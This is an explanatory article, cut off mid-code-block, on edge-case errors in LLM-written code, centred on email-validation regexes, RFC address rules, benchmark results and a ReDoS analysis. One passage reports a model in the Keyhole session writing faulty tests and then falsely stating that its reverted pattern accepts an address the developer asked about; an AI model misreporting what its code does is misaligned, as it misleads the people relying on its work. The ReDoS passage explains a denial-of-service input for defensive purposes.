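# Edge-Case Errors in Code Written by Language Models, with Email Validation as the Main Example

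## Specifications, edge cases and regular expressions

A large language model can write a program from a description in ordinary English. The program usually runs and gives the right answer on the inputs a person would think of first. Errors are more common on unusual inputs, which programmers call *edge cases*, such as an empty list, a negative number, or a string with one character out of place.

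Email validation is a good example. Most websites with a sign-up form use a short piece of code to check whether a string of characters is an email address. Programmers often write this check as a *regular expression* (regex), a compact pattern that matches some strings and not others, and a language model will write one on request. The task is harder than it looks because the rules for addresses go well beyond "some text, an @ sign, a domain".

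### From a prompt to a program

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It receives input text, called the *prompt*, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step with the longer text. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used this procedure with Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Each prompt contained the first line of a Python function, with its name and arguments, and a short description of what the function should do. Codex then produced the body token by token until it reached a stopping point such as the start of another function. Because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce a correct program on one attempt and a faulty one on the next.

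A language model writes a program without running it. According to *Understand language models*, part of the manual for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, a model only generates text, and other software has to carry out any action the text requests. Whether anybody tests the code therefore depends on how people use the model.

With *completion*, the editor shows a suggested line or block in dimmed text at the cursor. The programmer accepts it or keeps typing, and is responsible for checking any code they accept. In VS Code's tutorial for this feature, users type the comment "Sum the numbers in the array. Return 0 for an empty array." They accept a suggestion and then run three calls by hand, one of them on an empty array.

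An *agent* runs the model in a loop. The model generates a request for an action, such as editing a file or running tests. The editor performs the action and adds the output to the prompt, and the model generates the next request. VS Code's *Understand AI agents* describes an agent that adds validation to a form. It reads the existing code, changes it, adds or modifies tests, runs them, and makes another change if they fail. One sample request is "Add server-side validation and tests for invalid email addresses." The request doesn't specify which addresses are invalid, so the agent has to guess twice, once in the program and once in the tests. If it makes the same wrong guess both times, every test passes.

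The first program a model writes for a task, before any testing or repair, is its *one-shot draft*.

### What the program should do

A *specification* is the full set of rules for what a program must do on every input, and it can be long. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), one group of participants had to complete a template before implementing anything, with headings for inputs, outputs, constraints, properties that must hold in every valid run, forbidden behaviour, edge cases, and tie-breaking rules. Few people write all that down when they want a small function.

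Take `clamp(x, lo, hi)`, which forces a number into a range. With limits 0 and 10, it turns 15 into 10 and −3 into 0, and it leaves 5 alone. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, give it four rules:

- R1: if x is below lo, return lo.
- R2: if x is above hi, return hi.
- R3: otherwise return x.
- R4: if lo is greater than hi, raise an error.

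The model that wrote the code in their experiment saw only a short request in plain language, which left R4 out. One draft it returned was this:

```
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

The line satisfies R1, R2 and R3. But if someone swaps the limits, as in `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, it returns 10, which is above the supposed upper limit, when it should raise an error. An edge case is an input at or beyond a boundary of the specification. This call is an edge case, and so is the harmless `clamp(10, 0, 10)`, where x is exactly on a limit. R1 to R3 are *stated rules* because a request to clamp a number to a range conveys them. R4 is an *unstated rule* because it is part of the full specification but missing from the prompt.

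Existing software suggests that a good programmer could not have worked out R4 unaided, because existing functions handle swapped limits differently. The equivalent function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, returns the upper limit for every value, here 0. In CSS, the language that controls the look of web pages, `clamp` is equivalent to `max(MIN, min(VAL, MAX))`, according to a browser test file on Searchfox, an index of Mozilla's source code, so it returns the lower limit, here 10. In C++ the behaviour is undefined, according to openSUSE's *std::clamp* manual page, which means that any result is allowed. The draft above therefore matches the CSS function exactly but is a bug under the rules of Haeri and Ghelichi.

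Specialists have also omitted the requirement that `lo` be no greater than `hi`. Moene (2016) reported to the C++ standards committee that it had voted in the wrong version of the `clamp` proposal, which lacked this requirement, and the committee then had to add it.

A draft that breaks R2 gets something in the prompt wrong, while one that breaks R4 uses a default that differs from somebody else's choice. The user with swapped limits suffers either way, but the remedies differ, and an error rate that mixes the two kinds is hard to interpret.

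### Tests and oracles

A test consists of an input and an expected result. The standard software-testing glossary, which the testing company imbus reproduces, defines an expected result as predicted behaviour based on the specification "or another source". If the specification doesn't state a rule, the expected result may be based on a guess.

A test has an input and an expected result, and either can be wrong. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write tests for `chunk(items, size)`, which cuts a list into pieces and must raise an error if the size is below 1. The model tested that rule with `size=0` and correctly expected an error. The draft code already raised an error for 0 but not for −1, so the test passed and the bug went undetected.

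The opposite happened with `excel_column`, which converts a positive integer into a spreadsheet column name. Three separately generated sets of tests included `excel_column(0)` and expected an error, but the trusted reference program returns an empty string. A test that fails a correct program because it expects the wrong result produces a *false alarm*. Many programmers would prefer the error, and the specification doesn't cover this case because 0 is not a positive integer. The test counts as wrong only because its expected result differs from the reference program's output.

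An *oracle* is whatever determines the correct result for a test input, such as a written rule, a person or a trusted program. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used trusted reference solutions as oracles in *differential testing*, which runs the generated program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Oracles can also be wrong, and Liu and colleagues found errors in some of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a collection of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues published in 2021.

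Liu and colleagues also discarded every test input that broke a function's preconditions, such as a negative number where the task assumes a positive one. This is reasonable for arithmetic, where such an input may have no correct answer, but it means their tests barely measure how code handles invalid input. The same filter would leave half of an email validator's job untested, because a validator must also reject malformed strings.

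### Counting correct programs

Since a model's output varies from draft to draft, researchers generate several drafts per problem and report *pass@k*, the estimated chance that at least one of k drafts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues gave the formula now in common use. If a model writes n drafts for a problem and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k drafts, picked at random from the n without repeats, all fail. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success, and the published score is the average over all problems.

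Suppose a model writes ten drafts of `clamp`, and three include the check for swapped limits, so n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1 the result is 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For k = 5 it is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues rejected the simpler estimate because it is biased and comes out too low on average.

The value of c depends on the tests. If all ten drafts obey R1 to R3 and no test has lo above hi, then c = 10 and pass@1 is 1.0 for the same ten programs. Liu and colleagues describe a real case in which ChatGPT wrote a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The code sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep order, but it still passed every original HumanEval test.

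A high k also overstates how useful the model is to a user. A pass@5 of 0.92 helps only if something can pick out a working draft from the five. Chen and colleagues point out that a person using autocomplete has no unit tests to do this, so pass@1 is the relevant figure for code that somebody accepts at first sight.

### Reading a regular expression

Most characters in a regex stand for themselves, so `cat` matches "cat". The remaining notation makes it possible to describe many strings at once:

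- A *character class*, in square brackets, matches any one character from a set. `[a-z]` is one lowercase letter, and `[A-Za-z0-9]` is one letter or digit. A caret just inside the bracket reverses the set: `[^@]` is any one character except @.
- *Repetition* marks apply to the item before them. `+` means one or more, `*` zero or more, `?` zero or one, and `{2,}` two or more.
- *Alternation*, a vertical bar, offers a choice: `com|org` matches either word. Parentheses limit how far the choice extends.
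- *Anchors* match positions. `^` outside brackets is the start of the text and `$` is the end.

A plain dot matches almost any character. To match an actual dot, the programmer writes `\.` or puts the dot inside a character class. With that, a typical email pattern is readable:

```
^[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}$
```

The regular expression matches only if the whole text consists of one or more letters, digits or characters from the group `._%+-`; then an @ sign; then one or more letters, digits, dots or hyphens; then a dot; and then at least two letters.

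Many regex functions search for a match anywhere in the text, so without the anchors `^` and `$` this pattern would accept "write to bob@example.com today!", which contains an address. Combining anchors with alternation can also cause mistakes. Someone who wants to accept only "yes" or "no" might write `^yes|no$`. The bar splits the whole pattern, so the pattern accepts anything that starts with "yes" or ends with "no", including "yesterday" and "casino". The correct version is `^(yes|no)$`.

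Formally, a regex describes a *language*, the set of all strings it matches. The language of `^[ab]{2}$` has four members: aa, ab, ba and bb. The email pattern's language is infinite, because `+` sets no upper limit on length, so no list of test strings can cover it. The classical regex operations are concatenation, alternation and repetition. Çakar, Burmane and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Reuse All You Need?* that finite automata, simple abstract machines with a fixed number of states, can represent any pattern built from these operations. Modern regex tools add features such as *look-ahead*, which checks what comes next without consuming it, and *backreferences*, which require an earlier piece of text to appear again. These features make patterns harder to analyse mathematically.

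### Two directions of error

A pattern can differ from the specification in two ways. It can match a string that the specification forbids, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail to match a valid string, which is a *false rejection*. The email pattern above does both. It accepts `a@b..com`, although a domain cannot contain two dots in a row, and it rejects `o'brien@example.com`, although an apostrophe is legal before the @ sign. Loosening a pattern to fix false rejections often creates new false acceptances, and tightening it often creates new false rejections.

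Çakar and colleagues write that when a regex is used to check input, a pattern that is too liberal can let malicious strings through, and one that is too conservative blocks legitimate users. They add that where no practical formal standard exists, the regex can itself become the specification. There is then nothing independent to test it against.

People made both kinds of error long before language models wrote code. In *Demystifying Regular Expression Bugs*, Wang, Brown and colleagues (2021) examined regex fixes that developers had merged into Apache, Mozilla, Google and Facebook projects. In 165 cases the pattern itself behaved incorrectly. Of these, 102 rejected valid strings, 36 accepted invalid ones and 17 did both; most of the rest extracted the wrong piece of text. Wang and colleagues say the imbalance supports the view that developers prefer to write conservative patterns. It could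 also arise because their data contain only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. A user whose address is refused by a form will complain, while a malformed address may go unnoticed in a database for years, so false acceptances could be more common than the count suggests.

The evidence on programs that language models write has to show how often drafts fail on edge cases, for both stated and unstated rules, and which methods find those failures before a user does.

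## What counts as a valid email address, and where common patterns fail

Counting a validator's mistakes requires a definition of a valid address. Email has at least five, and they disagree about some ordinary-looking strings. Three come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs. RFC 5321 covers how servers pass mail to each other, RFC 5322 covers how a message is laid out, and RFC 6531 extends the transport rules to non-ASCII characters, such as accented letters. The HTML standard has its own shorter rule, which browsers apply to email fields in forms. Most users consider an address valid if it receives mail.

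### The transport rules

Every address has a *local part* before the @ sign and a domain after it. *SMTP* (RFC 5321; Klensin, 2008) gives two forms for the local part. The common one, a *dot-string*, is one or more runs of permitted characters separated by single dots. The permitted characters are letters, digits and 19 punctuation marks, including the plus sign and the apostrophe. A dot-string can't start or end with a dot or contain two dots in a row, so `a..b@example.com` is invalid.

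The other form, a *quoted string*, is enclosed in double quotation marks and may contain spaces and any printable character from ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. A quotation mark or backslash inside the string needs a backslash in front of it. Both `"john..doe"@example.org` and `" "@example.org`, whose local part is one space, are therefore valid. Klensin advises mail hosts against creating mailboxes that need quotation marks, and few people have seen one, but a validator that follows RFC 5321 has to accept them.

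A domain consists of labels separated by dots. Each label may contain only letters, digits and hyphens, not underscores, and must begin and end with a letter or digit. The grammar doesn't require a dot, so `admin@mailserver1` is valid, but mail to domains without a dot has never worked reliably, according to *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026). Only 11 top-level domains had mail records of their own in 2025, down from 18 in 2013. Many local systems used to treat a domain without a dot as an abbreviation, so when Czechoslovakia received the domain .cs in 1991, mail to addresses like `bob@cs` in computer science departments started to fail.

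An address may have an *address literal* in place of a domain. This is a numeric internet address in square brackets, as in `user@[127.0.0.1]`. Klensin included this form for machines that aren't in the domain name system. Each of the four numbers must be between 0 and 255, which is awkward to check with a regex. The obvious `[0-9]{1,3}` accepts 300, and an exact pattern has to handle ranges such as 200 to 249 and 250 to 255 separately. Klensin and Murchison warn that many sites refuse mail from such addresses because they suggest a badly configured or compromised server.

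Length is also limited. A local part can have at most 64 octets (bytes) and a domain at most 255. The whole path can have at most 256, including the angle brackets around the address, so the address itself can have at most 254. A 64-octet local part and the @ sign therefore leave only 189 for the domain, and a validator that only checks the two parts separately will miss this. Counting characters instead of octets causes another error once non-ASCII characters are allowed, since å takes two octets in UTF-8 and most Chinese characters take three. The length limits are less strict than the rest of the grammar, because Klensin lets a sender attempt longer items as long as it can cope when the receiving server refuses them.

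### Comments and the limits of a classical regex

*Internet Message Format* (RFC 5322; Resnick, 2008) describes addresses as they appear in message headers, where writers can add spaces, line breaks and comments in parentheses. It allows `jane(work account)@example.com` in a header, although it discourages comments next to the @ sign. Mail software ignores the comment and delivers to `jane@example.com`.

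Comments can contain other comments, as in `jane(work (old) account)@example.com`, to any depth. This rule alone puts the full grammar beyond a classical regex, which is equivalent to a finite automaton and so has no memory apart from its states. An automaton with m states can't correctly check every address that starts with a row of opening parentheses, followed by closing parentheses and `a@example.com`. There are m + 1 possible counts from 0 to m opening parentheses but only m states, so two different counts, i and a larger number j, must leave the automaton in the same state. If i closing parentheses and the rest of the address follow, it should accept the address with i opening parentheses and reject the one with j. But it's in the same state either way, so it gives the same answer to both and is wrong about one of them. An automaton with more states fails in the same way at a deeper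 level of nesting.

Leonard, Hildebrand and Hansen (2018) make the same distinction in *Regular Expressions for Internet Mail*. Addresses in the form servers use for delivery make up a regular language, which a finite automaton can recognise. The full syntax allows nested comments, so it needs a context-free grammar and a pushdown automaton, which keeps track of open parentheses on an unlimited stack. A programmer can still write a classical regex for comments nested up to a fixed depth by spelling out every level.

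A sign-up form doesn't need to accept comments in addresses, because they play no part in delivery. Digilicious' *Mailbox address syntax* therefore holds that nearly all validators should follow RFC 5321, and that citing RFC 5322 instead is a common mistake. The mistake also affects the domain, because Resnick's RFC 5322 gives it a deliberately liberal syntax and leaves the details to other standards. An early draft of the HTML rule borrowed that syntax, and a Google engineer objected in a 2009 message, *type=email validation is too loose for practical applications*, that it accepted `tkent@!!!!`.

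The IETF is revising both documents, but the changes shouldn't affect many validators. Murchison (2024), in *Revision of the core email specifications*, reported that the working group may make only corrections and clarifications, and expected to submit the texts for publication in early 2025. The IETF's steering group approved the new RFC 5322 that March and asked for it to be released together with the new RFC 5321 and Klensin and Murchison's statement on how to use them (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025). In May 2026 both revisions were still in the editor's queue because of a missing reference (IETF, *Revision of core Email specifications*). In early November the accompanying statement was in the queue too, waiting for input from its authors, so the 2008 texts were still the published standards. The texts are hard to read even for specialists. In a ballot comment on the revision of RFC 5321,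 the IETF's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2025), Deb Cooley found the text's complexity confusing.

### International addresses and the browser's rule

RFC 5321 on its own forbids characters outside ASCII. RFC 6531 permits them, so `grå@grå.org` is valid between servers that support the extension. The domain of such an address has an ASCII equivalent, in an encoding called Punycode, that old software can process. For example, 慕田峪长城.网址 becomes `xn--uist2j67d64zv30b.xn--ses554g` (WordPress, *Call for Testing*, 2026). The local part has no such equivalent, so a program must either accept the original characters or reject the address. These rules may become narrower, as *SMTPUTF8 address syntax* (Gulbrandsen and Yao, 2026) proposes a set that leaves out confusing or risky elements.

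The HTML standard takes a practical subset of ASCII addresses and drops quoted strings, comments and address literals. Its editors call this a "willful violation" of RFC 5322, whose syntax they consider too strict before the @ sign, too vague after it, and too lax about comments and quotation. The wording appears in a proposed amendment on GitHub. Before the @ sign the rule allows any mixture of the permitted characters and dots, so it accepts `a..b@example.com`. After it, each label must match

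```
[a-zA-Z0-9](?:[a-zA-Z0-9-]{0,61}[a-zA-Z0-9])?
```

This part of the pattern matches one letter or digit, optionally followed by up to 61 letters, digits or hyphens and a final letter or digit, for a maximum of 63 characters. (The `?:` only prevents the group from being stored.) The domain needs no dot, and MDN's *&lt;input type="email"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, lists `me@example` among its valid inputs. The proposed amendment would admit international addresses, but according to its text, no simple regex can describe their domains.

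Standards writers make edge-case errors too. A draft by W3C (2012), the web standards consortium, gave a grammar and a regex that was supposed to match the same strings. The grammar required at least one dot in the domain, but the regex did not. The printed regex also had a curly apostrophe where the grammar had a straight one, so anyone who copied it got a validator that rejects `o'brien@example.com`.

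### Whether an address accepts mail

No pattern can determine whether an address works, because that depends on a server and can change. The *Regular Expressions Cookbook* from O'Reilly gives the example `asdf@asdf.asdf`, which has valid syntax even though the top-level domain .asdf doesn't exist. Even sending a message may not show whether the address works. If nobody replies, the server may have silently discarded the message, a spam filter may have caught it, or the recipient may have deleted it.

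Some working addresses also break the rules. In a 2009 discussion of the HTML standard, Gregor presented an analysis of English Wikipedia users' addresses. Another participant concluded from the data that the only working addresses outside the draft rule had dots in odd places in the local part. Klensin and Murchison confirm that some systems allow leading, trailing or repeated dots, but recommend against using them. A validator that accepts `a..b@example.com` breaks RFC 5321, but it may be accepting a real user's working address.

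### Two generated patterns, worked by hand

Two published examples of model output show how far common patterns are from any of these definitions. Pattern A is the email pattern from the introduction to regular expressions above, apart from the order of the letters in its brackets:

```
^[a-zA-Z0-9._%+-]+@[a-zA-Z0-9.-]+\.[a-zA-Z]{2,}$
```

A developer got it from ChatGPT 4 by asking for a regex to validate an email address, and described the session in Keyhole Software's *Can AI Write Code Now?* (2024). The reply included a warning about the pattern's limits relative to RFC 5321 and RFC 5322 and advice to send a confirmation email. Pattern B is from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

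```
^\w+([\.-]?\w+)*@\w+([\.-]?\w+)*(\.\w{2,3})+$
```

Thoemmes (2025), in *Does Claude 3.7 Sonnet Generate Insecure Code?*, found this pattern in a note-taking application written by the model. Snyk, a security company, had asked for the application to be completely secure. The `\w` in the pattern matches a letter, a digit or an underscore.

Each case is one draft from one model, and both models are old by the standards of late 2026. The cases show what kinds of errors can occur, but estimating how often current models make them requires controlled experiments with many drafts.

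The table applies two of the definitions and both patterns to 13 addresses. The pattern columns assume JavaScript, the language of both applications.

| Address | RFC 5321 | HTML rule | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `jane.doe@example.com` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `jane+news@example.com` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `o'brien@example.com` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `a..b@example.com` | no | yes | yes | no |
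| `"john..doe"@example.org` | yes | no | no | no |
| `a@-example.com` | no | no | yes | no |
| `user@my_host.com` | no | no | no | yes |
| `admin@mailserver1` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `user@[127.0.0.1]` | yes | no | no | no |
| `user@example.info` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| `user@example.xn--p1ai` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `grå@grå.org` | with RFC 6531 | no | no | no |
| 65 letters, then `@example.com` | no, too long | yes | yes | yes |

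Pattern A accepts `a..b@example.com` because its first character class includes the dot and nothing prevents two in a row. It accepts `a@-example.com` because the second class allows a hyphen in any position. It rejects `o'brien@example.com` because the first class includes only four of the 19 legal punctuation marks, and the apostrophe is not among them. The last part of the domain must consist of letters, so Pattern A also rejects every address under `xn--p1ai`, the ASCII form of Russia's Cyrillic domain .рф, even when the local part is ordinary Latin text.

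Pattern B handles dots and hyphens better, because each one must have a word character on both sides. But it doesn't allow a plus sign, and it limits the last label to two or three characters, so it rejects .info and anything longer. Because `\w` includes the underscore, it also accepts the domain `my_host.com`, which RFC 5321 forbids. It rejects `grå@grå.org` in JavaScript, where `\w` covers only ASCII, but accepts it in Python 3, where `\w` normally includes accented letters.

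Measured against RFC 5321 with the international extension, Pattern A is wrong on nine of the 13 addresses, accepting three invalid ones and rejecting six valid ones. Pattern B is wrong on ten, accepting two invalid ones and rejecting eight valid ones. The HTML rule is wrong on five. These are hard cases, picked because the rules differ on them, so the totals aren't error rates. Some errors also matter more than others. Rejecting address literals will affect hardly anyone, but rejecting apostrophes can stop someone named O'Brien from opening an account.

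The Keyhole session also produced faulty tests. When the developer asked the model to allow only .com, .net and .gov, it changed the end of the pattern to `\.(com|net|gov)$`. It also added a separate list of allowed endings that the code never used, so adding .org to the list would have had no effect. In one test, the model marked `example@gov` as valid. The pattern requires a dot after the @ sign, so this test fails on code that does what the developer wanted. In another test, it marked `example@org` as invalid. That test passes only because the address has no dot, so it would still pass if the code allowed .org. When the developer objected to `example@gov`, the model went back to Pattern A and wrongly stated that this pattern accepts the address.

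### The final newline in Python

The table would need another column for Python because of the `$` sign. In JavaScript, `$` normally matches only at the very end of the text. In Python it also matches just before a newline character at the end:

```
import re
A = r"^[a-zA-Z0-9._%+-]+@[a-zA-Z0-9.-]+\.[a-zA-Z]{2,}$"

bool(re.match(A, "user@example.com\n"))      # True
bool(re.fullmatch(A, "user@example.com\n"))  # False
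```

The first call accepts a string that is invalid under every definition above. The newline may come from a file with one address per line, and it can later break a database lookup or a message header. `fullmatch` avoids the problem because the pattern must match the whole string. The error isn't visible from the pattern alone because it comes from how Python interprets `$`.

The problem is worse in Ruby, where `^` and `$` match at every line break, so a validator that uses them accepts several lines of arbitrary text if one line is a valid address. An example in O'Reilly's book puts a database command on the line above the address. The book recommends `\A` and `\Z` instead, which works in Python. In Ruby, Java and Perl, however, `\Z` also matches before a final newline, and the strict anchor is a lowercase `\z`.

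### How Pattern B can stall a server

Pattern B also has a security fault. Some inputs take so long to check that an attacker can use them to block a server. This attack is called *ReDoS*, short for regular expression denial of service.

The problem is in `\w+([\.-]?\w+)*`, which was probably meant to match words separated by a dot or hyphen. The question mark makes the separator optional, so the pattern can also split a plain run of letters into groups at any point. It can match "aaa" as aaa, aa+a, a+aa or a+a+a. A run of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not be a boundary between groups, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to divide the run. For n = 30, that is 2^29, or about 537 million.

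This makes no difference for a valid address, because the first attempt succeeds. Now suppose the input is 30 letters with no @ sign. Many regex engines, including those in JavaScript and Python, use *backtracking*, which means that when an attempt fails, they return to the last choice and try another option. The engine matches all 30 letters, finds no @ sign after them, and tries the next way of dividing the letters, even though every division will fail for the same reason. It then does the same with the first 29 letters, the first 28, and so on. For n letters, this adds up to 2^n − 1 searches for the @ sign, which is slightly more than a billion when n is 30.

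Every extra letter doubles the work. Thoemmes reports a run that took 3 seconds. With ten more letters, it would take 1,024 times as long, or about 51 minutes. The application ran on Node.js, which executes JavaScript on a single thread, so all other users of that process would have to wait.

Deleting the question mark from each of the two groups removes the exponential growth. The dot or hyphen becomes mandatory, so `\w+([\.-]\w+)*` can divide a run of letters in only one way. The new version of Pattern B matches exactly the same strings as the old one, which software can prove because the pattern uses only classical operations. It therefore makes the same mistakes about plus signs and .info. Pattern A never had exponential growth, because it doesn't put one repetition inside another.

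Ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem, since the regex checks valid addresses and most short invalid ones almost instantly. Snyk's scanner reported no issues in the application, and the company's human reviewers spotted the regex. Snyk sells scanners, so it has a motive to find flaws in generated code, but this finding reflects poorly on its product, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

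### The record of human validators

These mistakes predate language models. Phil Haack, a programmer who blogs at Haacked (2007), read the RFC after years of validating addresses without it, and concluded that nearly all the email regexes on the web were too strict. Null Program's *Don't Write Your Own E-mail Validator* (2008) reported that nine of the first ten search results for "email validation regex" led to patterns that rejected many common valid addresses. Most websites the Null Program blogger had tried refused plus signs, which Gmail users add to their addresses to sort their mail.

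These are the impressions of annoyed experts, as is the remark by Leonard and colleagues that at least 25 services had rejected or mangled one author's valid addresses in about three years. The Universal Acceptance Steering Group (UASG), which works to make software accept all domain names and email addresses, has carried out larger surveys. UASG's *Evaluation of Web Sites for Acceptance of a Variety of Email Addresses* (draft, June 2017) found that 91% of popular sites accepted an address with a new, short top-level domain but only 8% accepted every type of address tested. According to Domain Incite's report on the final version, staff entered seven addresses into forms on 749 leading websites, and 7% of the sites accepted them all. More than 20% had trouble with long top-level domains, such as a modern equivalent of .museum, and fewer than one in ten supported Arabic addresses.

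UASG's final report, *Evaluation of Websites for Acceptance of a Variety of Email Addresses*, suggests that developers copy a regex from GitHub or Stack Overflow and customise it. The surveyors had hoped to trace the failures to a few shared libraries, which could then be fixed. Pattern A still circulates through copying. Qodex's *Email Regex Python Validator* presents it as a typical Python pattern, with a doubled backslash before the dot. This works in an ordinary Python string, but in a raw string, which Python programmers normally use for regexes, the pattern would reject every ordinary address. Language models learn from public text and code, so pages like this are a likely source of Pattern A, though the Keyhole session gives no direct evidence of where the model got it.

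In 2019 the group repeated the survey on the top 1,000 websites, in a study that Datysgeld coordinated and described in *Are the World's Top Websites Truly Accessible for Global Audiences?* According to ccTLD.ru, the registry for Russia's domains, 97%, 84% and 50% of sites accepted the three best-supported types of address, and 7% to 13% accepted each of the other three. The method had changed since 2017, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. Both tested only whether a form accepted an address. A site that accepts one may still be unable to send mail to it, so the share of sites that fully support these addresses could be lower.

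In their draft report, UASG researchers called the browsers' own email field the most significant issue they had found. Many sites rely on this field, and it doesn't accept international local parts. The W3C's internationalisation group had already objected to this limit in 2017, in *Internationalization WG position on email input issues 845 and 538*. Browsers also differ in which addresses they accept. In *The Sad State of HTML Email Input Fields and IDNs*, Cardwell found that Firefox accepted `person@ü.example.com` as a preset value, while Chrome treated it as invalid but let users type the same address. In the Firefox bug report *&lt;input type=email&gt; does not support unicode in the localpart*, arnt describes a field that accepts ü after the @ sign but not before it.

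WordPress, the widely used publishing software, rejected every address with non-ASCII characters until 2026. That June, the project asked developers to test a version that accepts `grå@grå.org` if the site's database can store such characters. But Klensin and Murchison's list of common faults, from the same summer, still includes validators that refuse plus signs, quoted strings and non-ASCII characters.

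### Loose or strict

One response to this record is to check very little. O'Reilly's simplest pattern, `^\S+@\S+$`, requires only an @ sign with at least one character on each side and no spaces. The book argues that since a site has to send a message anyway to find out if an address works, letting some bad addresses through is better than blocking good ones. It also says the pattern never blocks a valid address, which isn't quite true, because a quoted local part can contain a space. In the 2009 debate over the HTML field, a participant whom Atkins quoted in a reply went further, suggesting that the field require only an @ sign, or nothing at all. The participant argued that, unlike with a month or a number, the user often knows better than the software whether an email address is right.

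The loose approach depends on the confirmation message. Digilicious gives the example of `some.user@gmil.com`, which is missing the "a" in "gmail". Every grammar accepts it, and so does a real mail server at that domain, so the message won't bounce. A site that treats the lack of a bounce as proof will store a wrong address. Before accepting the address, the site has to wait until the user clicks a link or enters a code from the message.

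Digilicious nevertheless makes the best case for strictness, arguing that validation should either be exact or hardly happen at all. Exact validation follows RFC 5321 and RFC 6531 in full, so that no working address fails. It is useful when addresses don't come from people filling in a form. For example, a company moving a million old customer records to a new system can't sensibly send each customer a confirmation request, but a malformed address is good evidence of a damaged record. Klensin and Murchison similarly advise mail systems that pass messages on to treat an address as valid unless it violates the transport syntax.

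Even specialists need to take care when deciding exactly which addresses are valid. Digilicious publishes lists of valid and invalid addresses for testing, and it lists `Jacqueline@[127.00.0.1]` as invalid. But Klensin's grammar allows one to three digits for each number in the IP address, with a value from 0 to 255, and "00" appears to satisfy that. If so, a program that follows the grammar would accept the address and fail the test.

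Security is a weaker argument for strict validation. Apostrophes and vertical bars are legal in addresses, but they can be dangerous if a program pastes them into a database command. O'Reilly recommends escaping these characters when passing the address on, which protects the database and still lets a user named O'Brien register. MDN adds that anyone can bypass browser checks, so the server has to run its own anyway.

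On a sign-up form, a loose check with a confirmation step is the better choice, because a false acceptance results in one undelivered message, while a false rejection can lose a customer. For bulk data, where nobody can confirm the addresses, an exact parser is better. Patterns A and B are poor choices for both jobs, because they reject addresses that work and accept others that break the standard.

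The developer who got Pattern A had asked only for a regex to validate an email address, without specifying which rules to apply. One more sentence in the prompt could have specified them, for example by naming the HTML rule or RFC 5321 without address literals. Most of the disagreements in the table are therefore about unstated rules.

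## How often generated programs fail at the edges

Published error rates for generated code range from 0% to 100%. Most of the spread comes from which inputs researchers test and how much of the specification they put in the prompt.

### More tests for HumanEval

In 2023, Liu and colleagues kept the 164 problems in HumanEval but added test inputs, using a tool they built called EvalPlus. For each problem, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and a few existing inputs and asked for interesting new ones, which produced about 30 *seed inputs*. Asking a model for thousands more would have been slow and expensive, so EvalPlus generated the rest without one, by *type-aware mutation*. It picked a random input from the pool of seeds, made a small change that suited the data type, and added the result to the pool if it met the function's preconditions. It could raise or lower an integer by 1,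 remove or repeat an item in a list, or remove or repeat a few characters in a string. EvalPlus then used differential testing, which marks a program as wrong if its output differs from the reference solution's.

The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1, and almost every score fell. The largest relative falls were 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

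The list-intersection program described earlier, which put its sorted results into a set, shows how an error could escape the old tests. Standard Python orders the integers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in ascending order. One of the original tests had exactly those common elements. A new input had 1, 6 and 8 in both lists. Since 8 leaves a remainder of 0, the program returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

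That program breaks a stated rule on an ordinary input. EvalPlus is good at exposing such errors, but it never tests invalid input, so it can't show when a program lacks checks for it.

### Drafts from incomplete requests

Haeri and Ghelichi changed the prompts instead. They mainly wanted to compare ways of writing tests, but they needed faulty programs to do so, and they let models produce these naturally. For each task, they wrote a full list of rules, a short request that covered normal behaviour but left out some of the rules, and a set of tests that no model saw. A draft counted as faulty if it failed any hidden test. In the core set, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote three drafts for each of eight tasks. The other sets used different tasks and sometimes other models.

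| Task set | Faulty drafts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Core set (8 tasks) | 30 of 48 | 62.5% |
| Held-out set (4 tasks) | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Later additions (6 tasks) | 42 of 54 | 78% |
| Published standards and library conventions (6 tasks) | 29 of 34 | 85% |
| Python library functions, described but not named (8 tasks) | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| HumanEval+ (24 problems) | 22 of 360 | 6% |
| Well-specified logic tasks (8 tasks) | 0 of 45 | 0% |

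Models from several companies have this problem. On the core and held-out tasks together, half of the drafts from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex and two thirds of those from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were faulty. Size helped a little. Claude Opus 4.8, the largest Claude model in the study, failed on 11 of 24 core drafts, while each of the two smaller ones failed on 15.

One faulty draft, for a task that splits a sum of money into n nearly equal parts, begins like this:

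```
def split(total_cents, n):
    if n <= 0:
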